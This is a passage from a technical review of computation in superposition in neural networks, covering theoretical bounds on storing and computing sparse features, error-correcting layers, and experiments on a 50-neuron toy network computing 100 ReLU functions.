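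For this case, Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer can make all pairwise ANDs of n features readable at a width of about √n/ε², ignoring powers of log n, for some encoding of the features. For a million features, √n is 1,000. The theorem allows the feature directions to be chosen to suit the layer, so it doesn't cover every encoding that an earlier layer might produce.

The stored vector by itself can be much narrower. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which features have random directions and every AND has its own threshold unit, so no neurons are shared. When log k is negligible compared with log n, a stored vector with about 8k log n dimensions is enough to make every output correct with high probability if each unit's threshold is halfway between the values for one and two active features. With the best threshold, 2k log n dimensions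 are enough.

Li and colleagues considered a second standard, under which the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. Meeting it takes twice as many dimensions, 16k log n or 4k log n. The outputs share the same stored features, so a rare unlucky case can produce many errors at once. Such cases raise the expected number of errors considerably but hardly change the probability that every output is correct.

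### Random layers make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues also asked whether a network could find such solutions from an ordinary starting point. They proved that a sufficiently wide layer makes all the ANDs readable before any training if its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and its biases are zero.

The readout for French and dog adds the activations of neurons whose weights for these two features have the same sign, subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If French is active and dog is not, the sign of a neuron's dog weight does not affect its activation. The two groups of neurons then have the same average activation, so the difference is zero.

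If both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With standard normal weights and no other active features, the average activation is about 0.80 when the signs match and 0.33 when they differ. The readout scales this gap to 1. Other active features narrow the gap, so the readout has to scale it up more, which also amplifies the noise.

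For fixed k, the error shrinks as 1/√m, ignoring powers of log n. A width on the order of 1/ε² is therefore enough for an error of ε, as with the designed connections. Random layers can also handle inputs in superposition, even when n is any fixed power of m, so the width of √n in the previous theorem is not a minimum. The inputs must have roughly equal length, which two more layers can ensure.

Experiments with small networks fit this result. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), networks trained on universal AND show a similar pattern of readouts when their first layer is frozen at random values. Training can also make functions share neurons on other tasks. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), 50 neurons appear to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features.

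The theorem implies that a function can be readable from a layer even if the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks could read arbitrary XORs of features from language models with linear probes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find the right readout, because the proof constructs the readouts from known weights.

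### Why readable features may not combine

Hänni and colleagues require readouts close to 0 or 1 because later layers in a deep network have to use the computed features as inputs. Linear separability is a weaker and more common condition. It only requires some weighted sum to be larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it, even if the difference is arbitrarily small.

Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, that range from −1 to 1. The first feature is "u is positive" and the second is "v is positive". Both are linearly separable. At u = v = 0.001 both features are present, while at u = −0.001 and v = 0.001 only the second is. When the input to a ReLU layer with fixed weights changes, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. However large the weights are, some pairs like this one are therefore too close together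 for a readout to be near 1 at the first point and near 0 at the second. So no single layer can make the AND of the two features readable within a small ε.

Hänni and colleagues make a stronger claim about this example, which is that no ReLU layer makes the AND even linearly separable. This is incorrect. The smaller of u and v is positive exactly when both are positive, and a layer can compute it as

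ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v).

But this only passes the problem on, because the difference between the two cases is still tiny in the next layer.

If two features can each be read to within ε, a layer can compute their AND to within 2ε as ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the readouts. But the bound on the error doubles with each layer. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to guarantee that 0 and 1 can be told apart.

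*Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses typical errors instead of this worst-case bound. It embeds many small networks, called circuits, in one large network where they share neurons. Only a few circuits are active on any input. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, and in the next layer the inactive circuits' weights feed these signals back to the active circuits as noise. Without correction, the errors grow in each layer by a factor of about the square root of the number of circuit neurons per real neuron, so with four circuit neurons per real neuron they roughly double in every layer.

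This source of error first appears in the second layer, so networks with a single computing layer, like the absolute-value network, don't have it. An earlier post on the same framework miscalculated how the error grows.

### Correcting errors between layers

Hänni and colleagues keep errors from growing by adding a layer after each layer of ANDs to remove the accumulated interference. In this correction layer, each feature has a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. An active feature adds 1 or −1 to each of its neurons, according to the sign. Each neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

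A few ReLUs can do the rounding. The function 3ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3. Adding shifted copies of it, for a total of eight ReLUs per neuron, produces a staircase with flat steps around the whole numbers. If the noise on a neuron is less than 1/3, the rounding removes it completely.

The corrected features are still in superposition. Each one shares some neurons with the active features, so reading it produces a new error of about √(k/m). If the rounding worked, these errors don't depend on how noisy the correction layer's input was, so the next layer of ANDs starts with small errors again.

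The rounding works only if the layer is wide enough. Each neuron in the correction layer belongs to about n/√(km) features. Nearly all of them are inactive, but each contributes its own reading error with a random sign. If these errors are about √(k/m) in size, the total noise on a neuron is about

√(k/m) × √(n/√(km)) = √n k^(1/4) / m^(3/4).

For fixed k, this noise estimate stays below 1/3 only if m is at least on the order of n^(2/3). For a million features, n^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times the √n in the single-layer theorem. The paper's abstract gives n^(2/3) even for a single layer of ANDs with inputs in superposition, but the theorem gives √n for that case. The noise estimate supports n^(2/3) if the features have random directions, while the theorem allows directions that suit the layer.

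Hänni and colleagues use correction layers to compute deep circuits. They consider a circuit with L steps, each of which computes about n logical functions of one or two earlier features, with at most k features active after any step. A network with 2L layers and a width of about n^(2/3)k², ignoring powers of log n, can compute this circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. L can be as large as any fixed power of n. Each step computes only a chosen list of functions, because computing a function of every pair of features would square the number of features each time.

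*Circuits in Superposition 2* also relies on flat regions to suppress noise. In its construction, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits receive negative inputs, so small errors can't get through them. Every neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise, so each circuit can use only a small fraction of the neurons.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests this framework with hand-coded weights, placing T circuits with d neurons per layer inside a larger network with D neurons per layer. The framework worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Superposition requires the circuits to have more neurons per layer in total than the network has, so Td must be greater than D. Both conditions hold only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, which left little room for superposition in networks that could run on a laptop.

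### How far the constructions apply

Rounding is possible only because the correct values are 0 and 1. If a feature can take any value in a range, the layer can't distinguish a small error from a slightly different correct value. The absolute-value network handles continuous values, but it has only one hidden layer and no guarantee on its errors. Hänni and colleagues expect that real networks also contain features with continuous values or more than two states, and they leave open whether a significant fraction of those networks' features are sparse.

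The savings in deep circuits also depend strongly on sparsity. A width of n^(2/3)k² is smaller than n only if n is greater than k⁶. With ten active features (k = 10), n must be more than a million, even before we include the constants and the powers of log n.

The constants also make the required layer large. With four active features, the estimated noise on each neuron of the correction layer has a standard deviation of about 1.4√n/m^(3/4). To keep the noise below 1/3 on nearly all neurons, the standard deviation should be at most about 1/12. To hold more features than neurons, the correction layer then needs more than 80,000 neurons, each made of eight ReLUs. A better design might need far fewer.

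The result on deep circuits also has weaker support than the single-layer theorems. The paper only sketches the proof, and Shi and colleagues describe the supporting material as a draft. All of these widths are upper bounds, which show that some network of that size is enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, proves lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters that such computations require.

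## How many features can a layer store, and how many can it compute?

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, m, as long as only a few are active at once. The number it can compute grows much more slowly. If a network must be able to compute any chosen list of functions, the list can contain at most about m² of them, because the network's weights have to encode which functions are on it.

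### How many directions fit

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a linear map can reduce any n points to about log n dimensions while changing the distances between them only slightly. If the points are perpendicular unit vectors, they remain almost perpendicular after the mapping.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a short proof with random signs. Every direction gets m coordinates of size 1/√m, and a coin toss decides each sign. The inner product of two such directions is the average of m random signs, which is rarely far from zero. The probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below n²e^(−mμ²/2). As long as this number is at most 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. This holds for all n up to

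e^(mμ²/4).

With m = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives e²⁵, or about 70 billion directions, and doubling m squares that number. The result depends heavily on μ. With m still at 10,000 but μ = 0.05, the formula gives only about 500 directions, fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular directions the space has anyway.

### Why small overlaps are not enough

A limit on pairwise overlaps doesn't ensure that a decoder can recover features from the sum of their directions. Eleven unit vectors can be spread evenly in a ten-dimensional subspace, so that every pair has an inner product of −0.1. These overlaps are within the limit of 0.1, but the vectors add up to zero, like the three colours at 120 degrees in an earlier example. If all eleven features are active with value 1, the activations are the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues make this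 point with three directions in a plane.

Random directions are very unlikely to include such a set, but the limit on pairs doesn't rule one out. A guarantee has to cover the combined overlap of all the features that can be active together. The number of dimensions needed depends on the readout and on whether it has to work for every input or only for most.

### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for both to hold. Each readout must be within ε of the feature's true value on every input where at most k features are active and feature values lie between −1 and 1.

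Random directions give an upper bound. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any readout. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula above gives a sufficient width of

m = 4k² ln n / ε².

For a fixed k and ε, the number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the width. But the required width grows with the square of the number of active features.

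A cleverer arrangement can't improve this by much. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least on the order of

(k²/log k) log(n/k),

provided that ε is greater than √5 k^(3/2)/√n. With a million features and ten active, this condition means that ε must be above 0.07. Shi and colleagues state the result for a fixed ε below 1/2 and for k at most on the order of log n.

The proof has to allow for readouts that don't use a feature's own direction. A feature's readout direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and the feature directions can overlap strongly with one another. In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors. They add one long vector to each of them to get the feature directions, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to get the readout directions. If the added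 vectors have length 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The readouts still work, even though each has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each readout must point almost the same way as its feature.

Garg and colleagues therefore study the n × n matrix of inner products between readout directions and feature directions. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A low-rank matrix can't be close to the identity in every entry, so if m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some readout to receive this much interference from at least 2k other features.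 At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are all active with value 1.

Borobia and colleagues note that a linear readout of more features than dimensions can never be exact, but a threshold can still identify yes-or-no features without error. For example, a threshold of 1/2 works whenever every readout is off by less than 1/2. The lower bound still applies to such features. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't change how the required width grows. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the weighted sum inside it is above some threshold in exactly those cases.

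This is consistent with the earlier examples in which a ReLU made a large difference. In those examples, the ReLU reduced the average error on sparse inputs, but the readout still failed when two opposite features were active together. The requirement here is stricter because the readout must work on every allowed input.

### One linear map for typical inputs

The required m grows as k² because the readout must work for every input. In the worst case, k overlaps of about 1/√m all have the same sign and add up to k/√m, which is small only if m is much larger than k². If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and their sum is about √(k/m), so m only has to be much larger than k.

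Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a bound. Take any set of k active features and then draw the directions at random. Without other noise, all n readouts are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For a million features, ten of them active, an allowed error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1%, this formula gives about 1,500 dimensions. The formula that covers every input gives about 22,000. At the smaller width, on average at most 1% of the possible sets of ten active features fail. Both widths are sufficient, and both are conservative. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, Vompa found that a calculation based on the normal distribution predicted rare failures more closely than the bound used for the smaller width.

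The ReLU readout from the earlier sections follows the same pattern. With random inputs, it can identify up to about m/log n active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if it has to work for every input, it can handle only about √(m/log n) active features when the feature directions are random. With equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same size, it can handle about √m.

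### Sparse optimization

A more elaborate decoder can work for every input without the number of dimensions growing quadratically. Many lists of feature values produce the same activations. Basis pursuit, a standard method of compressed sensing, picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features from about k log(n/k) dimensions.

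The directions are suitable if every small set of them behaves almost like a perpendicular set. Random directions have this property with high probability, but a set that includes the eleven directions above does not.

The table below compares the formulas for a million features. It ignores constant factors and uses natural logarithms, so it shows how the requirements grow but doesn't give the width a real layer would need.

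| Readout | Has to work for | Width | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every input | k² log n | 1,380 | 5,530 |
| One linear map | most inputs | k log n | 138 | 276 |
| Sparse optimization | every input | k log(n/k) | 115 | 216 |

A single layer can't run basis pursuit, but several layers together might do something similar. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding, and concludes that language models could store features more densely than a linear readout can recover. The proof doesn't show that trained models actually decode this way.

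If activations have limited precision, what any decoder can recover is also limited. Shi and colleagues note that m coordinates with q distinguishable values each can represent at most q^m different messages. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features from a million, so identifying them takes 178 bits. With 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, the layer needs at least 23 dimensions. Counting bits also gives a much stricter limit on computation.

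### Counting tasks

In the model of Li and colleagues, a short stored vector is enough to read off the AND of every pair of features, but only because each AND has its own threshold unit. The number of neurons needed to compute these new features therefore grows with the number of pairs, even though the vector that stores the original features stays short.

Adler and Shavit ask how many neurons are necessary if they can be shared. Their network has to compute the ANDs of n′ pairs of features and output the results in a given order. The same architecture must work for any list of pairs and any order, with its parameters chosen for each task.

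If the parameters contain B bits in total, they have at most 2^B different settings, so the network can perform at most 2^B different tasks. Now fix the n′ pairs and change only the order of the results. There are n′! = 1 × 2 × … × n′ orders, and each is a separate task. The parameters therefore need at least

log₂(n′!) ≈ n′ log₂ n′ − 1.44n′

bits, which is on the order of n′ log n′. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits. With 8 bits per parameter, the network needs about 2.3 million parameters. A single layer that connects m neurons to m neurons has m² weights, so m must be at least about 1,520.

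More generally, a network with a fixed number of such layers, m neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter can hold only a constant times m² bits, so it needs on the order of √(n′ log n′) neurons per layer to compute n′ features. Equivalently, m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Before this result, nothing ruled out that the number of features a network can compute grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

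The argument makes no assumptions about the activation function or the network's internal workings. It also holds if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε < 1/2 of the inputs. In that case, Adler and Shavit consider only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, so that the network's behaviour still identifies the intended order. There are at least ((1 − 2ε)n′)! such orders. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, a million ANDs still require about 14.5 million bits.

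This calculation uses the n′ inputs in which exactly one listed pair is active. On a random pair of active features, a network that always outputs zero would usually be right, because most pairs aren't on a short list.

### What the bound covers

Much of the information in this count specifies the order of the results. A network that makes no errors and only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, needs about n′ log(N/n′) bits, where N is the number of possible pairs. This is still on the order of n′ log n when the set contains a small enough share of the pairs, but it falls to the order of n′ when the set contains a constant fraction of them, such as half. If errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only a bound on the order of n′. They acknowledge that the limit for ordered results may overstate the difficulty of tasks where order doesn't matter.

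The bound also applies to the total number of parameters. A network with L layers has about Lm² parameters, so a deeper network can be narrower. The bound assumes that the network must be able to perform any task in the family, and a particular task may need far fewer parameters.

The bound is hard to apply directly to a trained language model, which computes only one function. Adler and Shavit suggest applying it to the architecture before training. If training on the same words in different random orders led to sufficiently different models, the architecture would need at least on the order of r log r bits of parameters for a text of r words. They don't prove that the models would differ enough. They also interpret the bound as a limit on how far pruning or distillation can shrink a model. Shi and colleagues reply that this interpretation would require showing that the model's tasks and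 parameters meet the proof's assumptions.

### A construction with shared channels

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. Its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Each feature has a random set of about log n′ neurons, and their average activation gives the feature's value plus a small false signal.

Each AND gets a channel, which is another random set of about log n′ neurons. The computation has four steps:

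1. The network reads the two input features and adds both values to every neuron in the channel.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so its ReLU gives 1 if both features are active and 0 if only one is.
3. The network averages the channel's neurons and adds the result to a new random set of neurons, which represents the output feature.
4. Further ReLUs set small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1.

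Reading features from one set of neurons and writing them to another are both linear operations, so Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices in advance and use only the m × m result. The network therefore never needs a separate neuron for each of the n′ features.

They also study a simpler task that shows where the width comes from. The network only has to move n features to new places, and we can assume that one feature is active. Each neuron belongs to about n log n/m features. The false reading of an inactive feature is about log n/m on average, because its neurons rarely coincide with those of the active one. Each neuron therefore collects a total false signal of about

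n(log n)²/m².

For a million features, log n is about 14. With 30,000 neurons, each neuron belongs to about 467 features and each false reading averages 0.00047, so the total is about 0.22, which is small enough for the last step to remove. To keep the total below a fixed limit as n grows, m has to grow like √n log n.

The theorem for ANDs gives the same growth, √n′ log n′. This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of only √(log n′). (The paper's abstract prints √(n′ log n′), which would match the lower bound, but the theorem proves the slightly larger width.)

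Channels work well for features that appear in few ANDs. A feature that appears in t ANDs has about t log n′ neurons, so two such features share about (t log n′)²/m neurons by chance. When t is n′^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million ANDs, they share about log n′ neurons, as many as a whole channel contains. Features that appear in more ANDs would share too many, so the network gives each of them a single random set of neurons and reads an AND from the overlap of two sets, as in the universal AND construction. ANDs that combine a frequent feature with an infrequent one need special treatment. Small trained networks also develop channels, as the next section describes.

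The finished network makes no errors, and any number of copies can run in sequence without accumulating noise. By comparison, the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues can compute only about m^(3/2) functions per step for a fixed k, ignoring logarithms. But Adler and Shavit's basic result allows only two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k2^k log n. For ten active features, k2^k is more than 10,000, which cancels the reduction in width unless the number of ANDs is enormous.

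Some assumption about sparsity seems necessary. If a single layer could compute the ANDs for all inputs, however many features were active, with even a little sharing of neurons, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. This conjecture from complexity theory is that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large collection of vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

### Why universal AND can be smaller

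The universal AND construction of the previous section seems to violate the lower bound. For the ANDs of all pairs of a million features, √(n′ log n′) is about 3.7 million neurons, but the construction uses only about √n, or 1,000, ignoring constants and powers of log n.

Universal AND is one fixed task, so there is no contradiction. It always includes every pair, and the order of the results doesn't matter. The family of possible tasks therefore has only one member, and specifying the task takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits of the parameters.

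A later layer's input weights select particular ANDs by including the readouts for them. For the network to output chosen ANDs in a chosen order, its weights must contain the n′ log n′ bits somewhere.

Shi and colleagues argue that the small errors Hänni and colleagues allow do not explain the difference, even though Adler and Shavit's network is exact. If every readout is off by less than 1/2, a threshold makes it exact.

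### Parameters limit the number of circuits

Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the argument from ANDs to arbitrary computations in *Circuits in Superposition*, the first post on embedding small circuits in one large network. If at most k circuits are active at a time, the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits together, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each circuit has d neurons per layer and the large network has m, about m²/(kd²) circuits fit, compared with m/d if the circuits shared no neurons.

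The corrected analysis in *Circuits in Superposition 2* still finds that the number of circuits grows with the number of parameters. But if every active circuit has to work on every input, the limit is about

m²/(k²d²).

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons per layer, each circuit has 10 neurons per layer, and 5 circuits are active at a time. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network would fit 1,000 circuits. The corrected formula gives 40,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the layer only had to store the circuits' activations, the corresponding estimate would be about 7 billion. The constants matter a great deal in practice, since the limit found with the hand-coded networks of the previous section would allow only 4,000 circuits here.

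The limit depends on parameters because of interference. The noise in a stored feature depends only on the k active features, but the noise in an active circuit depends on the weights of all T circuits, because the weights of inactive circuits also pass on noise.

Bushnaq and Mendel also give an argument from information theory, similar to Adler and Shavit's. Each circuit takes a certain number of bits to specify, and the large network must have at least as many bits as its circuits need in total. They summarise this as "There is no superposition in parameter space". The argument treats the circuits as separate, but circuits that do similar things can share some weights. *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns that their errors may then add up instead of cancelling.

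## Do small networks learn to compute in superposition?

Some small networks learn to compute more functions than they have neurons, but this depends on the task and the loss function, and other effects can be mistaken for it. In the best-studied example, a network with 50 neurons has to compute 100 functions. Its loss was lower than computing 50 of the functions separately could explain, but researchers traced the advantage to a flaw in the task rather than to computation in superposition. On a later version of the task without the flaw, a network does seem to compute all 100 functions with shared neurons, but only when trained with a different loss.

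### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* as a test case for methods that divide a network's weights into parts with separate functions. It has 100 inputs, each zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Its 50 neurons must compute ReLU(xᵢ) for every input xᵢ.

One neuron can do this exactly for one input, so the network could handle 50 inputs exactly and drop the other 50 by outputting zero for them. This is called the naive solution. A dropped input causes no error when it is negative. When it is positive, the squared error averages 1/3, so the average over positive and negative values is 1/6. With half of the inputs dropped, the loss per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083.

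With sparse inputs, the trained network reached a loss of about 0.06. It responded to all 100 inputs about equally, at roughly 70% of the correct strength, and several neurons contributed to each output. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues took the low loss as evidence that the network computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

### An unintended term in the target

In the original design, a fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional space, assigning each input a unit vector. The neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a residual connection adds the embedded vector to what they write. Output i is the inner product of this sum with the unit vector for input i. The target was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so the residual connection was supposed to supply xᵢ, leaving the neurons to compute only ReLU(xᵢ).

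But the 100 directions are not exactly perpendicular. Their inner products are typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 in size, so the residual connection delivers xᵢ plus a small multiple of every other active input. To reach the target, the neurons also have to cancel these multiples. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the task is equivalent to training 50 neurons directly on

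y = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and each other entry is the negative of the inner product of two directions. The result first appeared in a June 2025 post with the same title.

In this form of the task, M can be changed on its own. The network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs when M was set to zero, but it still did with a random M. A symmetric random M reproduced the original results almost exactly. The network's advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

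The mixing term might still have helped only during training, by leading the network to a solution that also works without it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on targets without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

### How mixing can lower the loss

It seems odd that an additional term in the target could make the task easier. A calculation for inputs with one active value shows how it can. Write W₁ for the input weights of the neurons and W₂ for their output weights, and suppose that W₁ has no negative entries, which is nearly true of the trained network. A negative input then leaves every neuron at zero. For positive inputs the network is linear, with the matrix G = W₂W₁, which has rank at most 50. The loss per active input is

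(‖G − (I + M)‖² + ‖M‖²) / 600,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² stands for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the error on positive inputs and the second the error on negative ones.

If M = 0, the network has to approximate the identity with a matrix of rank 50. As with the linear networks in an earlier section, the squared distance is at least 100 − 50 = 50, whichever 50 directions the network keeps. The minimum loss is therefore 50/600, which is the naive loss.

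With mixing, I + M stretches some directions and shrinks others. The network can keep the 50 that matter most and lose the 50 that matter least, which reduces the first term. The second term grows more slowly than the first shrinks, as long as M is small. For a large random symmetric M, the loss is lowest, at about 0.063, when the entries have a typical size of about 0.028. Both numbers are close to the experimental ones, although the calculation ignores the limits that nonnegative input weights place on G.

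The trained weights also fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, the directions that I + M stretches most. The network preserved about 50 singular directions and strongly weakened the rest.

They also built weights by hand from M alone, using a factorisation in which one factor has no negative entries. These weights beat the naive loss over a range of mixing strengths, but they were less sparse than the trained weights and had a higher loss. The full mechanism therefore remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

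The experiments show that the low loss was not evidence that the network computed 100 ReLU functions. In the sparse regime each output did depend on a combination of neurons, so the experiments do not show that each neuron served only one input. But without mixing, sharing neurons in this way has no advantage over dropping half of the inputs.

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). Trained on the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the errors instead.

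Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them gives large errors much more weight relative to small ones. An error of 1 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, and as much as ten thousand of them when errors are raised to the fourth power.

Suppose a single input is active with value 1. A network that shares neurons gives a response of a on the correct output and a false signal on each of the other 99. For 100 directions in 50 dimensions, the Welch bound says that the largest overlap is at least about 0.1, so take each false signal to be 0.1a. With squared errors, the loss is approximately

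(1 − a)² + 99 × (0.1a)² ≈ (1 − a)² + a².

This is lowest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The naive solution has an error of 1 on half of the inputs and none on the others, so its average is also 1/2. With fourth powers, the naive average is still 1/2, but sharing does far better:

| Exponent | Naive solution | Shared neurons | Best response a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
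| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

At an exponent of exactly 2, the two solutions do equally well, and inputs with several active values can make the naive one better. For example, a negative input can lower the activation of a neuron that a positive input depends on, which never happens if each neuron handles only one input.

In the experiments too, the error was spread much more evenly across features when the loss used an exponent above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every larger exponent they tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8). It varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

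With fourth powers, the naive solution had about 28 times the trained network's loss. A stronger baseline computes 50 functions exactly and adds a constant to the other outputs to replace the bias that the network lacks. This baseline had about 26 times the trained network's loss, and a random network had 56 times.

A network can learn to share neurons under squared error, as the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues did. But that network has a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove negative false signals. The outputs here are linear, so every false signal, positive or negative, adds to the loss. This difference probably explains at least part of why the exponent matters so much here.

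### How the trained network computes 100 functions

In the network trained on fourth powers, two inputs are active at a time on average (p = 0.02). The input weights fall into two separate groups, large positive ones around 0.34 and slightly negative ones around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords, so two features share only about 0.6 neurons on average.

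A single positive input activates the neurons in its codeword, while the small negative weights keep the others at zero. A negative input keeps its codeword neurons at zero and only slightly activates the others, which suits the target output of zero. The pseudoinverse of the input weights is the matrix that comes closest to undoing them, and the output weights are close to a scaled copy of it, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The readout for a feature therefore mostly adds up the activations of the neurons in its codeword.

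Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by intervening on the hidden layer. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they moved the activations that one feature produced to the codeword neurons of the other. The second feature's output was then the strongest in all cases. Which neurons are active therefore matters much more for identifying a feature than the exact strengths of their activations.

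They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

The exact codewords matter little as long as they are spread evenly over the neurons. Random codewords of five neurons gave 1.90 times the trained loss. When every neuron also belonged to the same number of codewords, and the overlaps were as small and even as possible, the loss was only 1.12 times the trained loss. This was slightly better than the result with the network's own codewords and three numbers.

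As the calculation above suggests, the network's responses are too weak. When only one feature is active, the output rises by about 0.81 for each unit of input, instead of 1. Weakening every response also weakens the false signals on the many inactive features.

### What remains unexplained

The last 13% of the loss comes from details that the three numbers leave out, including variation among the large input weights. Letting each input weight take its own value, with the same codewords, lowers the loss to 1.05 times the trained network's loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so differences in that number can't fully explain the variation.

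The readout is also not exactly a pseudoinverse. Replacing the trained readout with a pseudoinverse raises the loss by 15%, but training a network with this restriction from the start raises it by only 5%. Most of the 15% increase therefore occurs because the input weights had adapted to a slightly different readout.

The errors were also evenly distributed in networks of other sizes. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and inputs compressed into 500 dimensions, the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 0.06. With 100 features compressed into 50 dimensions before they reached the neurons, it was 0.20. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treat these results only as indications of superposition, because they didn't check these networks for codewords.

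The codewords resemble the random connections in the universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues point out that the trained network has a single layer, continuous inputs and no error correction, so it doesn't confirm the guarantees that Hänni and colleagues proved for yes-or-no features.

### Does training improve on random weights?

In the experiments of Borobia and colleagues described earlier, networks trained on fourth powers could recover more active features than random directions could. To find out which weights produce this advantage, they compared three kinds of network, each with twice as many features as neurons. Training with fourth powers adjusted both the input and output weights in the first kind, but only the output weights in the second, where the input weights stayed random. The third kind was untrained. For each network, they calculated the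 number of active features below which a linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature.

| Trained weights | 50 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Output only | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| None | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

The limit depends only on the input weights, so training the output weights could not have raised it. The output weights also behaved differently when the input weights were trained too. With 200 neurons and random input weights, training only the output weights reduced the loss to less than a quarter of what the pseudoinverse readout gave, but nearly doubled the interference. When both were trained, the loss was almost ten times lower than with the pseudoinverse, and interference was within 2% of the minimum.

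With 400 neurons, the limit was 10.5 after training and 8.9 without it, a smaller gap than with 200 neurons. But every network had the same number of training steps, so the largest ones may have needed more.

Networks trained with squared error did worse by this measure than untrained networks. The worst-placed feature could no longer be detected reliably once two features were active.

### Trained networks for universal AND

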